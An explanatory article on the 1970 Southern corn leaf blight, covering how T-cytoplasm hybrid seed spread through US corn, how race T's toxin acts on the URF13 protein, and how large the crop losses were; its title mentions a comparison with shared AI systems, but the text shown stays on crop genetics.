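# Crop genetic uniformity and the 1970 Southern corn leaf blight, with its use as a comparison for shared AI systems

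## Hybrid seed and the spread of one cytoplasm through American corn

The fungus *Bipolaris maydis* causes Southern corn leaf blight, a disease of corn (maize). Older sources call the fungus *Helminthosporium maydis*, and others *Cochliobolus heterostrophus*. In 1970 a new race, race T, spread through the eastern half of the United States and reduced the national corn crop by about 15 percent. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* reports that an estimated 85 to 90 percent of the corn grown that year contained Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or T cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. T cytoplasm stops a corn plant from making viable pollen, and it also made the plants highly susceptible to race T.

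T cytoplasm let seed companies produce seed with less labour, but it was of no use to farmers in their own fields.

### Making hybrid seed

A corn plant has separate male and female flowers. The tassel at the top sheds pollen, and the ears lower on the stalk grow silks. Each silk needs a grain of pollen to produce a kernel. In an ordinary field, the wind carries the pollen more or less at random. American farmers planted such open-pollinated corn until hybrid varieties arrived in the 1920s, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025).

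Hybrid corn grows from seed that a company makes by crossing inbred parent lines. To create an inbred line, a breeder pollinates a plant with its own pollen and repeats this with its offspring for several generations, until the line breeds true. The resulting plants are practically identical, but weak. The geneticist George Shull found that crossing two of these lines gave offspring as uniform as their parents but much more vigorous, and in some cases more productive than the original open-pollinated corn. The hybrid's own offspring are less vigorous, so the farmer buys new seed every season.

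Shull had little success in persuading agronomists to adopt the method. Mangelsdorf (1975), in *Donald Forsha Jones*, explained that an average farmer could not afford the hybrid seed because it had to form on weak inbred plants, which bore very little of it. Donald Jones, then a young geneticist at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, solved this problem in 1917 by adding a second round of crossing. He crossed a single cross (a hybrid of two inbred strains) from one variety with a single cross from another. When he grew this "double cross" in 1918, it yielded more than either parent. Its seed was also cheaper because it had formed on vigorous hybrid plants.

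Hybrids covered 22.9 percent of US corn acreage in 1939, 78.3 percent in 1949 and 94.8 percent in 1959, according to Mangelsdorf. By 1969 they covered practically all of the acreage. The average yield rose from 25.7 bushels an acre in 1929 to 80 in 1969, though fertiliser accounted for part of the increase.

To make the cross on a commercial scale, a company plants the two parents in alternating rows, in a field isolated from other corn. One parent supplies the pollen, and the other, the seed parent, bears the hybrid seed on its ears. But the seed parent has tassels too, and any kernel it fertilises with its own pollen will grow into a lower-yielding plant without hybrid vigour. Workers therefore have to pull off the seed parent's tassels before they shed pollen, which is called detasselling. *Development of a novel recessive genetic male sterility system*, a much more recent paper, describes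 it as still the industry's predominant method.

In the 1950s, producing hybrid seed took a large workforce to remove the tassels from the seed parents. Fessenden, in *Detasseling Doom*, a 1957 article in the University of Missouri's alumni magazine, estimated that the country needed about eight million bushels of hybrid seed a year, enough for more than 60 million acres. On the peak day of the season, some 125,000 people removed tassels, and one firm employed more than 20,000. Most were casual labourers whom the companies had to find and train each summer, and the work had to be done even in wet weather. When the season was wet or workers were scarce, some of the seed parents pollinated themselves, which lowered the quality of the seed.

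Detasselling also damages the plant, because it removes leaves along with the tassel. *Ms44-SPT*, a study of seed production in sub-Saharan Africa, found an average loss of 2.9 leaves and a 14 percent reduction in seed yield. Machines can do more damage than detasselling by hand, with losses of up to 40 percent. A seed parent that never shed pollen would therefore save wages and produce more seed.

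### Inheritance through the seed parent

Most of a corn plant's genes are in the cell nucleus, and the plant gets half of these from its seed parent and half from its pollen parent. A small number are in the mitochondria, which lie in the cytoplasm and supply the cell with energy. Corn inherits its mitochondrial genes only from the seed parent, so each generation keeps the cytoplasm of its seed parent, whichever pollen the breeder uses.

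Some cytoplasms make a corn plant male-sterile. Its ears are normal and set seed with pollen from another plant, but its tassel produces no working pollen. In plants with T cytoplasm, the failure occurs in the tapetum, a layer of the anther rich in mitochondria that supplies nutrients to developing pollen. The tapetum breaks down too early, according to the review *The Genetics, Pathology, and Molecular Biology of T-Cytoplasm Male Sterility in Maize* (1999). Because the cause is in the cytoplasm, all the plant's offspring inherit it.

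Marcus Rhoades had already described a cytoplasmic sterility in corn in 1933, but his stock seems to have been lost later. The Texas type was found in the mid-1930s, when Paul Mangelsdorf, a former assistant of Jones's and later the author of the memoir, was working at the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station. He noticed male-sterile plants in the variety Mexican June and in two varieties derived from it, Golden June and Honey June. *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn*, an early note for fellow maize geneticists, adds that the sterility proved to be cytoplasmic only later.

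Jones, Mangelsdorf and a Texas colleague, Rogers, then worked out how to use the Texas cytoplasm in seed production, sometimes together and sometimes separately. Jones also shared the material with others. The breeder's report *Fertility Restorers* describes about 25 single crosses, grown in 1952, between widely used inbreds and a Texas-sterile version of WF9 that Jones had supplied. WF9 was an inbred common in commercial hybrids.

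### Why breeders settled on the Texas type

Several other sterile cytoplasms were available, including one from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and one from Brazil. Seed companies want a cytoplasm that reliably keeps the seed parent sterile, in hot summers and cool ones, and with whatever nuclear genes the breeder is using. Many inbreds carry nuclear genes that partly or wholly undo the sterility.

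The Texas type stayed sterile much more reliably than the Brazilian or USDA types. In *Control mechanisms of cytoplasmic male sterility*, Everett (1952) repeated an observation of Jones's about an inbred named C142. When C142 was crossed onto Brazilian sterile plants, all the offspring produced pollen, at 20 to 50 percent of the normal amount. When it was crossed onto a Texas-sterile inbred, the offspring produced no more than 1 percent, on two plants. Everett then put pollen from three other inbreds on USDA-type and Texas-type sterile plants. Two of the three restored some pollen to the offspring of the USDA plants but none to the offspring of the Texas plants. The third, Ky21, restored nearly normal pollen production even in the Texas type.

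Edwardson (1953), in *Restoration of fertility to cytoplasmic male-sterile corn*, reported similar results from a wider trial, which crossed 42 inbreds onto Texas-sterile lines. Only four restored fertility completely, and another four gave a mixture that included some fertile plants. He contrasted this with tests on a different sterile stock, in which all 250 inbreds restored full fertility. A cytoplasm like that is useless to a seed company because its sterility disappears at the first cross.

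Later experience supported the breeders' judgment, at least on sterility. Shike reported in *When the Corn Died* that the T type became popular because its sterility did not break down in hot weather. The USDA type, which geneticists now call S, was prone to revert. The patent *LBN Cytoplasm* refers to several hundred known cases in which S-type plants regained fertility and passed it on.

Trials in seed fields were encouraging too. Loring M. Jones, in *Male sterility*, reported that pilot production fields in the summer of 1952 averaged less than 0.5 percent pollen fertility, and that the sterile fields yielded considerably more seed than the normal ones. None of these trials tested for disease, and there was no obvious reason to, since nobody in the United States had yet seen cytoplasm determine a corn plant's susceptibility to a disease.

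### Giving the farmer's plants their pollen back

A sterile seed parent creates a problem for farmers who plant the hybrid seed to harvest grain, because a field where no plant sheds pollen produces no grain.

Seed companies first dealt with this by mixing sterile and fertile seed. Fessenden describes the usual procedure as the Missouri researchers Marcus Zuber and Clarence Grogan explained it. Of every six seed-parent rows, the company planted four with the sterile version of a cross and two with the ordinary fertile version. Workers detasselled only the two fertile rows, which cut detasselling by two-thirds. The company harvested all six rows together and blended the seed, so that the fertile plants would pollinate the sterile ones in the farmer's field.

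The more elegant solution used the same nuclear genes that had caused trouble for earlier breeders. A restorer gene is a nuclear gene that lets a plant make normal pollen despite a sterile cytoplasm. Edwardson found that one such gene was enough to restore fertility in two US inbreds and that a third inbred seemed to need two. If the breeder puts restorer genes into the pollen parent, the hybrid seed gets the sterile cytoplasm from the seed parent and the restorer from the pollen parent. The seed parent needs no detasselling, and the farmer's plants shed pollen as usual.

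Fessenden's example of a double cross is US 13, which combines the four inbreds WF9, 38-11, L317 and Hy. The table lists the seed parent of each cross first.

| Plant | Nuclear genes | Cytoplasm | Pollen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WF9, sterile version | WF9 | Texas | none |
| Seed parent: sterile WF9 × 38-11 | half WF9, half 38-11 | Texas | none |
| Pollen parent: L317 × Hy, with restorer genes | half L317, half Hy | normal | normal |
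| US 13, the farmer's crop | about a quarter from each inbred | Texas | restored |

A restorer gene masks the sterility without changing the cytoplasm. When breeders let restored plants pollinate themselves, about a quarter of the offspring were sterile, the share expected to inherit no copy of a single restorer gene, so the sterilising factor was still present. Everett also tested whether pollen could transmit the factor by crossing pollen from restored plants onto an ordinary fertile inbred. Of 115 offspring, 106 had at least 95 percent good pollen, and the worst had about 60 percent. The pollen evidently did not carry the factor, as expected if it is in the cytoplasm, which is inherited through the mother.

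As a side effect, the move from blending to restoring cut the share of plants with normal cytoplasm in a farmer's field from about a third to none, assuming that all six rows had yielded alike when seed was blended. Mangelsdorf notes that the restorer genes made no difference to a hybrid's susceptibility to the blight.

In 1956 Jones received the first United States patent on a genetic technique, for the use of restorer genes. Much of the seed industry disputed it. Research Corporation, to which Jones had assigned the patent, sued one group of growers in 1963 and added other companies and individuals to the suit the next year, according to the court's order in *Research Corp. v. Pfister Associated Growers, Inc.* After long litigation, the industry generally accepted the patent and paid royalties.

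### One cytoplasm under many names

Breeders added T cytoplasm to inbreds like WF9 by backcrossing, which means repeatedly crossing a plant's offspring to the same parent.

The breeder begins with any Texas-sterile plant and pollinates it with WF9. The offspring get half their nuclear genes from WF9 and all their cytoplasm from the Texas plant. Pollinating them with WF9 again raises the WF9 share to three-quarters on average, and each further backcross halves the remaining share of the Texas plant's nuclear genes. After n backcrosses the expected WF9 share is 1 − (1/2)^(n+1), or 98.4 percent after five and 99.6 percent after seven. Fessenden gives five to seven generations as the usual time for a conversion. The resulting line is nearly the same as WF9 but makes no pollen, so the breeder maintains it by pollinating each generation with ordinary WF9.

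Modern sequencing confirms the arithmetic fairly well. In *Speed breeding accelerates the conversion of waxy maize inbreds*, Pavliuchenkova, Simonenko and colleagues (2026) transferred two inbreds into another sterile cytoplasm, type C. In one line, genomic similarity to the original inbred rose from 50.3 percent after the first cross to 96.5 percent after five backcrosses. In the other, it reached 98.3 percent.

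Each cross leaves fewer of the original Texas plant's nuclear genes, but the cytoplasm is still 100 percent Texas after the seventh. A breeder who converts twenty inbreds therefore ends up with twenty lines that differ as much as ever in height, maturity and yield but share one set of mitochondrial genes. By the winter of 1952–53 the US seed trade was already converting key inbreds, and *Cytoplasmic male-sterility*, a report from Brazil, describes the same work on ten commercial inbreds there.

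A double-cross hybrid such as US 13 gets its nuclear genes from four inbreds but its cytoplasm from only one, the seed parent of its seed parent. Converting that one inbred was enough to put T cytoplasm into every plant of every restored hybrid in which it held that position, regardless of which company made the cross or what brand name it used.

Converting a hybrid to T cytoplasm was a separate step after breeding, and occasionally a hybrid reached the field without it. A scientist who joined the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred in 1970 told Shike about one of these, a new hybrid numbered 3369A. He gave his father enough seed for 15 acres in Indiana, and that summer farmers drove in from all over to see what his father had done differently.

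The Missouri researchers had predicted in 1957 that detasselling would be obsolete within a decade, and they were nearly right. According to Bauer, seed companies used male-sterile cytoplasm widely from the early 1960s, and it reached 85 to 90 percent of the crop by 1970. The Pioneer scientist remembered the share as about 80 percent, and Pavliuchenkova and colleagues give up to 85 percent. The differences between these estimates hardly matter for what followed. In the spring of 1970 the Illinois plant pathologist Art Hooker, whose words Shike reprints, acknowledged that American hybrids came from many different inbreds but warned that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform."

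The nuclear genes were also becoming less varied. Breeders had developed stronger inbreds, which made it practical to sell single crosses, which have two inbred parents instead of the four in a double cross. Mangelsdorf thought male sterility had probably contributed to this change. Jones had pointed out in 1958 that such uniform hybrids carried a risk of disease.

### Uniformity, vulnerability and monoculture

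Genetic uniformity means that the plants of a crop share the same genes, or one particular gene. This does no harm by itself. Farmers and processors want plants that ripen together and grow to the same height, and a uniform crop may be uniformly resistant to a disease.

Genetic vulnerability is a narrower idea. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) defines it as the condition of a crop whose genetic makeup leaves it uniformly susceptible to a pest, pathogen or environmental hazard, creating the potential for a disaster. The risk grows as the trait that governs susceptibility becomes more uniform and as plants with that trait cover more land. Uniformity in other traits does not matter. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but a single fungus almost wiped them out because they shared a susceptibility to it. The National Research Council calls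 such cases unusual in a population that diverse. Mangelsdorf worried about a similar pattern in the new dwarf wheats and rices of the 1960s, which varied in most of their heredity but shared dwarfing genes within each crop.

People use the word "monoculture" for at least three things. It can mean one species over a large area, as when a county grows only corn, one variety whose plants are near copies of one another, or one trait shared by plants that otherwise differ. American corn in 1970 was a monoculture of species in much of the Midwest and a monoculture of trait almost everywhere, but it was not a monoculture of one variety. Popular accounts often miss this. Sidik (2023), in *The Next Pandemic Could Strike Crops, Not People*, describes T-cytoplasm corn as a "strain" and a "variety" that formed the genetic basis of up to 90 percent of the crop, which suggests that farmers were all planting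 the same corn. Farmers were planting many hybrids, but even a cautious farmer who bought several from rival companies could have had the same cytoplasm in every row.

A vulnerable crop can go years without an epidemic. Plant pathologists hold that a widespread outbreak requires a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen, and weather that suits the pathogen, and Bauer applies these three conditions to 1970. The blight fungus does best in warm, damp weather, and drought restricted it in the western Corn Belt that year even though plenty of susceptible corn grew there.

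Of the three, people had chosen only the host. The seed industry had spread it across most of the country during the 1960s, and warm, wet summers are not unusual in the eastern United States. The virulent pathogen had been missing. *Bipolaris maydis* was already present, but until 1969 Americans knew it as the cause of a disease that seldom severely damaged leaves or yields.

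## How the fungus killed T-cytoplasm corn and spared the rest

The older race O of *Bipolaris maydis*, first described in 1925, and the new race T both infect corn, but only race T makes T-toxin. This poison kills the cells of plants with T cytoplasm but does little to plants with normal cytoplasm. The difference is due to one protein, which is present in the mitochondria of T-cytoplasm corn and absent from normal corn.

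### A gene made from pieces of others

Biologists call the protein URF13 and its gene *T-urf13*. The gene is 345 bases long, enough to encode 115 amino acids, and the protein is small, with a mass of 13 kilodaltons. The gene seems to have formed when stretches of mitochondrial DNA broke and rejoined in the wrong places.

Accounts differ on where the pieces came from. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* (Condon, Leng and colleagues, 2013) lists two mitochondrial genes and one chloroplast gene. The review *The Role of Non-Coding RNAs in Cytoplasmic Male Sterility in Flowering Plants* mentions only two genes, both mitochondrial (*atp6* and *rrn26*), along with at least seven separate recombinations.

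DNA comparisons settle most of this. *A five-base-pair insertion is associated with mutation to male fertility* (Wise, Pring and Gengenbach, 1986) reports that 86 consecutive bases in the gene exactly match the DNA just beyond the end of *rrn26*, a gene for part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Farther along, another 47 bases match *rrn26* itself. Sekine and colleagues count 88 of the gene's 115 codons (the three-base units that each specify an amino acid) as matching the DNA beyond the end of *rrn26*, which cells do not normally transcribe.

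According to *Transcriptional analysis of the mitochondrial gene URF13-T in T cytoplasm*, the same repeated sequence lies in front of both *atp6* and *T-urf13*, and most transcripts of both genes start there. The region in front of *atp6* therefore supplied the means of switching *T-urf13* on, while *rrn26* and its surroundings supplied most or all of the protein-coding part. These comparisons place no chloroplast DNA in the coding part, so if a chloroplast gene contributed anything, it was probably to the DNA nearby. The plant kept working copies of *atp6* and *rrn26* elsewhere in its mitochondria, so it could carry the new gene without losing the old ones.

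### From the toxin to a dead leaf

URF13 sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion. Each copy crosses the membrane three times, and the copies cluster together, probably in groups of four. This membrane has to be a good barrier because the mitochondrion uses energy from its fuel to push protons across it. The protons then flow back through an enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work.

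When T-toxin binds to a cluster of URF13, the cluster changes shape and opens a water-filled pore. The voltage across the membrane collapses, calcium and other small molecules leak out, and the mitochondrion swells. With some fuels it consumes oxygen faster than before, because it keeps burning fuel without storing the energy. The cell then dies. *Bipolaris maydis* is a necrotroph, a fungus that kills plant tissue and feeds on the remains, so it can spread from the dead patch. Normal corn has no URF13 for the toxin to bind, so race T has no such advantage there.

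The evidence that URF13 is enough to cause all this comes from organisms other than corn. In 1988 Dewey and co-workers put *T-urf13* into *Escherichia coli* and found that T-toxin disrupted the bacterium's respiration. Huang, Lee and colleagues (1990), in *Expression in yeast of the T-URF13 protein from Texas male-sterile maize mitochondria*, call this the first direct evidence that URF13 causes sensitivity to the toxin. They then put the gene into baker's yeast, which, unlike *E. coli*, has mitochondria.

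Huang's team gave URF13 a leader, a short sequence that directs a protein into the mitochondria. Yeast with this version grew poorly on glycerol, which it can use only by respiring, when the medium contained either T-toxin or methomyl, an insecticide that damages T-cytoplasm mitochondria in the same way. On glucose, which yeast can ferment without its mitochondria, methomyl made little difference. When the team spread single cells on glycerol plates containing methomyl, only about a quarter of the usual number of colonies grew, and all of them had lost the introduced gene.

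Yeast that made URF13 without the leader stayed healthy. Similar amounts of the protein stuck to the outside of its mitochondria, but T-toxin and methomyl had no significant effect on the mitochondria, so the protein evidently has to be inside them. The sensitive yeast reacted less strongly to T-toxin than corn mitochondria do, possibly because it contained much less URF13.

### Why breeders could not keep one trait and drop the other

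Seed companies would have liked a plant that was still male-sterile but no longer susceptible to the fungus. The closest anyone came to searching directly for one was a series of experiments at the University of Minnesota, which Burle Gengenbach and co-workers first reported in 1977.

Researchers grew cells of T-cytoplasm corn in culture, on a medium with enough toxin to slow their growth. Over many months, they repeatedly moved the cultures that grew best to higher toxin concentrations, regenerating whole plants along the way. Plants from the early rounds were still susceptible and male-sterile. After more rounds, every regenerated plant was resistant. Most also shed pollen, although the researchers had selected only for resistance.

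A larger follow-up, *Mitochondrial DNA Variation in Maize Plants Regenerated During Tissue Culture Selection* (Gengenbach, Connelly and colleagues, 1981), described 167 resistant plants, of which 97 were fertile and 70 were not. Seed companies needed resistant plants that were also sterile, but many of the 70 had deformed tassels or other abnormalities, and 32 came from a single cell line. Most came from cultures more than two years old. The team attempted about 20 crosses on resistant sterile plants and got no viable seed, so nobody could test whether their sterility was the useful, cytoplasmic kind.

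Some of the fertile plants also had sterile offspring, and the team could test a few of these by crossing them with normal pollen. Eleven crosses succeeded, and 182 of the 184 plants they produced were fertile. Stable cytoplasmic sterility would have passed to all 184. Over three generations, the team never found cytoplasmic sterility without susceptibility to the toxin.

Resistance was clearly cytoplasmic. When the researchers put pollen from resistant plants onto ordinary T-cytoplasm plants, all 2,533 first-generation offspring they tested were susceptible. The mitochondrial DNA of the resistant plants resembled the Texas type, with small new changes, rather than the normal type. This counted against another explanation the team considered, that the original cells had contained a few normal mitochondria that took over once the toxin was present.

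Brettell and colleagues (1980), in *Reversion of Texas male-sterile cytoplasm maize in culture*, got fertile, resistant plants even from control cultures that had never been exposed to the toxin. They also found one plant that was fertile but still sensitive. Gengenbach and Umbeck (1982), in *Characteristics of T-cytoplasm revertants from tissue culture*, offered a likely explanation. Among 162 plants that they regenerated without toxin, eight were altered or had altered offspring. A few of these had fertile tassels but susceptible leaves, apparently because the tassel and the leaves had grown from different cells. In the next generation, fertility and resistance occurred together again.

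Gengenbach and Umbeck then compared the mitochondrial DNA of the lines from Minnesota. A fragment of about 6,600 bases had changed in 14 of 15 fertile, resistant lines and in none of 34 sterile, susceptible ones. Wise, Pring and Gengenbach sequenced part of the fragment from the one exception, later labelled T-4, and found one substituted base followed by a five-base insertion in the middle of *T-urf13*. In two other lines, a 3,000-base deletion had removed the region where the T-4 insertion lies.

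Cells read a gene three bases at a time, so inserting five bases garbles everything after that point. In T-4, the garbled sequence soon reaches a stop signal. In *URF13-T codes for a 13kd polypeptide*, Wise, Fliss and colleagues put the shortened protein at about 8 kilodaltons instead of 13. T-4 plants were both fertile and resistant, and the researchers found no other change in the region. So small a mutation is unlikely to have removed both sterility and susceptibility unless the same gene caused both.

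Ordinary breeding therefore could not separate the sterility from the sensitivity to the toxin. Breeders separate two traits by crossing plants and looking for offspring that have one trait without the other because the parents' chromosomes exchanged segments. Corn inherits its mitochondrial genes only from the seed parent, so there is no second set from the pollen parent for them to exchange segments with. Even an exchange could not have separated these traits, because a single gene causes both. In principle, a subtler mutation might stop the toxin from binding while leaving the sterility intact, but none turned up among these plants.

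Restorer genes left plants susceptible because they do not remove all the URF13. Two of them, *Rf1* and *Rf2*, together considerably reduce the amount in the mitochondria, but Huang and colleagues note that the toxin still affects the restored plants.

### How URF13 prevents pollen

Researchers understand the susceptibility much better than the sterility for which breeders chose the cytoplasm. T-toxin cannot cause the sterility, since T-cytoplasm plants are sterile even without the fungus. The presence of URF13 alone doesn't explain it either, because Huang's team purified the protein from shoots and young ears, which grow normally. Something about the tapetum, the layer that feeds the developing pollen, must make it unusually sensitive.

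T-cytoplasm corn needs two restorer genes, *Rf1* and *Rf2*, to make pollen. *Rf1* reduces the amount of URF13, but the plant stays sterile without *Rf2*, so having less URF13 is not enough. *Rf2* does not affect URF13, according to the review *What Does the Molecular Genetics of Different Types of Restorer-of-Fertility Genes Imply?*. The gene encodes an enzyme that oxidises aldehydes, a large class of reactive chemicals, and nobody knows which of them matters in the anther.

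One broad explanation for the pollen failure is that proteins like URF13 are toxic in themselves. The other is that they leave the mitochondria short of energy when pollen development needs a lot of it. A recent paper on rapeseed, *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*, favours toxicity for URF13 and treats it as separate from the damage done by the pores. The energy explanation would fit the tapetum's unusually large supply of mitochondria. Neither explanation yet accounts for why the rest of the plant is unharmed, or what *Rf2* does.

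### Where race T got its toxin

The fungus's DNA was also rearranged, but on a much larger scale. Race T has DNA that race O lacks, amounting to 1.2 million bases according to Condon, Leng and colleagues, and about one million according to Haridas, González and colleagues (2023) in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*.

Haridas's team located ten genes for making T-toxin, together called *Tox1*, within about 844,000 bases of DNA specific to race T. The genes make up only roughly 30,000 of those bases, and almost all the DNA around them is repetitive. Earlier sequencing methods read DNA in short pieces and could not show how the genes were arranged, because the repeated stretches look so similar. Longer reads showed six of the genes on one chromosome and four on another. Both groups lie where two chromosomes of a race O ancestor swapped segments.

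Haridas and colleagues sequenced four race T strains, including field isolates from New York and Hawaii, and found the ten genes in the same positions, order and direction in all of them. Such an unusual arrangement is unlikely to have arisen twice, and they conclude that race T arose once, in a strain of race O, and spread from there.

The evidence that this happened recently is weaker. Condon, Leng and colleagues counted single-base differences between several strains and a reference strain of race O. Two race T field strains differed from the reference at 30,624 and 33,552 positions, while a race O field strain differed at 50,864. If race T were as old as race O, its strains should have had time to diverge as far, so the lower counts suggest a younger lineage. However, the comparison relies on a single race O field strain, which earlier work had found to be more diverse than any other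 field isolate examined.

Nobody knows when race T first appeared. The isolates in collections all come from within a few years of the epidemic, so they cannot show whether the race was new in the late 1960s or had existed for some time at numbers too low to notice. Haridas and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They note that race T is less fit than race O unless something strongly favours it, and that it disappeared from the field once farmers stopped planting T-cytoplasm corn. That counts somewhat against the race having existed unnoticed for long, although it could have survived at low numbers where nobody was looking. In either case, the spread of T cytoplasm gave race T an enormous advantage despite its usual lower fitness.

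The toxin genes are much older than the race. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, searched fungal genomes for counterparts of *Tox1* and found them in nine other species. In each, the genes form one compact cluster, which is probably the original arrangement. The closest relatives of *Bipolaris maydis*, more than 50 species in the same genus, lack these genes.

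If the fungus had inherited the genes from a distant ancestor, at least some of those relatives should have kept them. Condon, Elliott and colleagues therefore argue that the fungus acquired the genes by horizontal gene transfer, the movement of DNA from one species into another without sexual reproduction. The donor is unknown. None of the species with compact clusters showed T-toxin activity in a laboratory test, so they probably use their versions of the genes to make something else.

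### A second fungus with the same target

Like race T, the fungus *Phyllosticta maydis* (now called *Didymella zeae-maydis*) exploits URF13 with its own poison, PM-toxin. It causes yellow leaf blight, which first appeared in Ohio in 1965 and soon afterwards in most of the corn-growing states. JGI, the genome institute of the US Department of Energy, reports that only corn with T cytoplasm was highly susceptible to the disease.

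The two toxins are similar families of long carbon chains, with 33 to 35 carbon atoms in PM-toxin and 35 to 41 in T-toxin, and both act on URF13. Huang's sensitive yeast grew poorly with either toxin. Every known isolate of *Phyllosticta* makes its toxin, while *Bipolaris maydis* also has the comparatively harmless race O, which does not make T-toxin.

Condon, Elliott and colleagues found that the two fungi did not exchange *Tox1* DNA at the time of the epidemic. So two distantly related fungi, each with its own copy of the genes, were noticed on the same corn within about five years. This is less surprising given how much of that corn there was, since any fungus able to make such a toxin would have done well on it. A single unlucky mutation in *Bipolaris maydis* therefore cannot fully explain the crop's vulnerability.

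### Victoria oats

American farmers had already lost a crop to a close relative of the corn blight fungus. In the 1940s, many grew oats with *Pc-2*, a gene from the variety Victoria that breeders had introduced to protect against crown rust. The related fungus, *Bipolaris victoriae*, attacked the oats that carried *Pc-2* and caused widespread destruction in 20 states. According to JGI's *Cochliobolus heterostrophus race T strain*, breeders had introduced *Pc-2* and T cytoplasm each less than 30 years before its epidemic.

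*Bipolaris victoriae* makes a toxin called victorin, which, like T-toxin, kills only plants with a particular gene, but it works quite differently. Crown rust can feed only on living cells. Plants commonly resist such parasites by detecting the attack and killing the cells around it, which starves the parasite. *Bipolaris victoriae* feeds on dead tissue, so it would benefit from the same response, which victorin appears to trigger.

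The best evidence for this comes from *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that biologists study in the laboratory. Victorin harms it only if it has LOV1, a protein with the structure of a disease-resistance protein. LOV1 guards a second protein, TRXh5, and triggers cell death when victorin attacks TRXh5, as *Identification of candidate genes responsible for the susceptibility of apple* explains in discussing a similar apple disease.

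The evidence for oats is less complete. Condon, Leng and colleagues describe the gene that makes oats susceptible to victorin as presumably the same as the rust-resistance gene *Pc-2*. But *A chromosome-level, fully phased genome assembly of the oat crown rust fungus* reports that nobody had yet isolated any rust-resistance gene from oats, and that the link between the resistance and the susceptibility was still not understood.

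If the same gene causes both rust resistance and blight susceptibility, oat breeders had a harder choice than corn seed companies. A seed company could go back to normal cytoplasm, hire people to pull tassels again, and sell farmers much the same hybrid. An oat breeder who removed *Pc-2* to stop the blight would also have lost the rust protection the gene was used for.

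## The 1970 epidemic and the recovery of 1971

Race T was in the Midwest before 1970. Late in the summer of 1969, ears rotted inside their husks and stalks fell over in a few cornfields in southern Iowa, and soon after in Illinois and Indiana. Doyle (2001), in *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President*, a chapter reposted from the 1985 book *Altered Harvest*, also mentions an unexplained ear rot on a few seed farms in 1968. The losses were small, and farmers planted the 1970 crop as usual.

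### From Florida to Ontario

In February 1970 the disease appeared near Belle Glade in southern Florida. By 20 May there were heavy infestations in southern Alabama and Mississippi, and by 18 June the fungus had covered Florida and most of Mississippi and reached the Texas coast. According to Bauer, moist winds then carried enormous numbers of spores north into Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri. From there the disease entered the Corn Belt, the group of Midwestern states that grows most American corn. It spread through Illinois, eastern Iowa, Indiana and Ohio, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

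Damp weather helped the fungus at every stage. A spore needs only a thin film of water on a leaf to get into the plant, and tan spots appear within about a day. The lower leaves, which stay dampest, usually show them first, and wind and splashing rain then carry new spores upwards. Doyle puts the time between generations at ten days, which allows about 18 generations in the six months between the first Florida report and the fungus's arrival in Ontario. In good conditions for the fungus, a susceptible plant could be dead 10 to 14 days after the lesions began to spread. The fungus destroyed the grain in infected ears, and plants with rotted stalks fell over before harvest.

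Corn Belt farmers had already planted when the danger became clear. Heistad (1984), in *Crop seeds, part 1*, interviewed Phil Specht, who was working a 900-acre farm in east central Iowa in 1970. One hot Sunday afternoon in August, a neighbour told Specht to get in his truck because the corn was dying, and they drove all over the township looking at fields.

In the western Corn Belt, the drought reduced yields but also kept the leaves too dry for the disease to build up.

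The government was slow to see how bad the damage was. On 1 August the USDA was still predicting a record crop of 4.7 billion bushels. MacDonald recalls in *The Applications of Remote Sensing to Corn Blight Detection and Crop Yield* that forecasts of the national loss rose from a few percent in August to 15 percent by November. In Indiana, production fell by 20 percent, and the USDA declared 64 counties disaster areas.

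### How much corn the blight destroyed

The usual figure of 15 percent is a good measure of the shortfall in the 1970 harvest, but it is less accurate for losses from the blight alone.

Bauer compares the 1 July forecast of 83.1 bushels an acre with the December harvest estimate of 71.7 bushels. The fall is 13.7 percent, though he gives it as 15. He also estimates that production fell about 700 million bushels short of an original forecast of 4.8 billion, or 14.6 percent. Rounding, or a slightly smaller harvested area than expected, could explain the difference between 13.7 and 14.6 percent. L. A. Tatum's 1971 article in *Science* put the loss at 710 million bushels, which is 14.8 percent of the same forecast. Among later accounts, Bruns's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (2017) gives a loss of 15 percent, and *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*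 gives about 16 percent.

Measuring the loss against past yields instead of a forecast gives nearly the same answer. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) fitted a straight line to each county's yields from 1950 to 1969 and extended it by one year. National production in 1970 was about 15 percent below the total projected from these county trends.

Neither calculation separates the blight from the weather. Bauer says his 700 million bushels include the effects of severe drought in some areas, so the fungus did not cause the whole shortfall. But northern states had unusually good growing weather, and their extra corn hides some of the damage elsewhere. Art Hooker, the Illinois plant pathologist who had warned of the uniform cytoplasm that spring, said in 1972 that national disease losses could have been larger without the dry weather in the west and the good yields in the north.

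The regional figures give some idea of the blight's share. Clough (1971), in *Outlook for Feed*, a talk by a USDA analyst, compared the 1970 crop with the average of the previous five years:

- Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, which usually grew about a third of the country's corn, were about 15 percent below average because of blight.
- North Carolina, Tennessee, Kentucky and Georgia harvested only 70 percent of an average crop, but they grew just 5 percent of the national total.
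- The western Corn Belt, with nearly 40 percent of the total, was a little below average, mostly because of dry weather.
- Production in the Lake States was 14 percent above average.

The shortfall in the first two groups is about 6.5 percent of an average national crop. This is a low estimate of the blight's effect. It leaves out the damage in eastern Iowa and Missouri, and it uses the five-year average as a baseline, although yields had been rising and a normal 1970 crop would have been larger. The true figure is probably between 6.5 percent and the mid-teens, but the harvest statistics don't narrow the range further.

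Some published loss estimates are much higher than the usual 15 percent. Shike gives 25 percent, and Doyle gives both 15 percent and 1.02 billion bushels, which is about 21 percent of the forecast. Farmers harvested 4.1 billion bushels, so the higher figures can be right only if the crop would otherwise have been far above the forecast.

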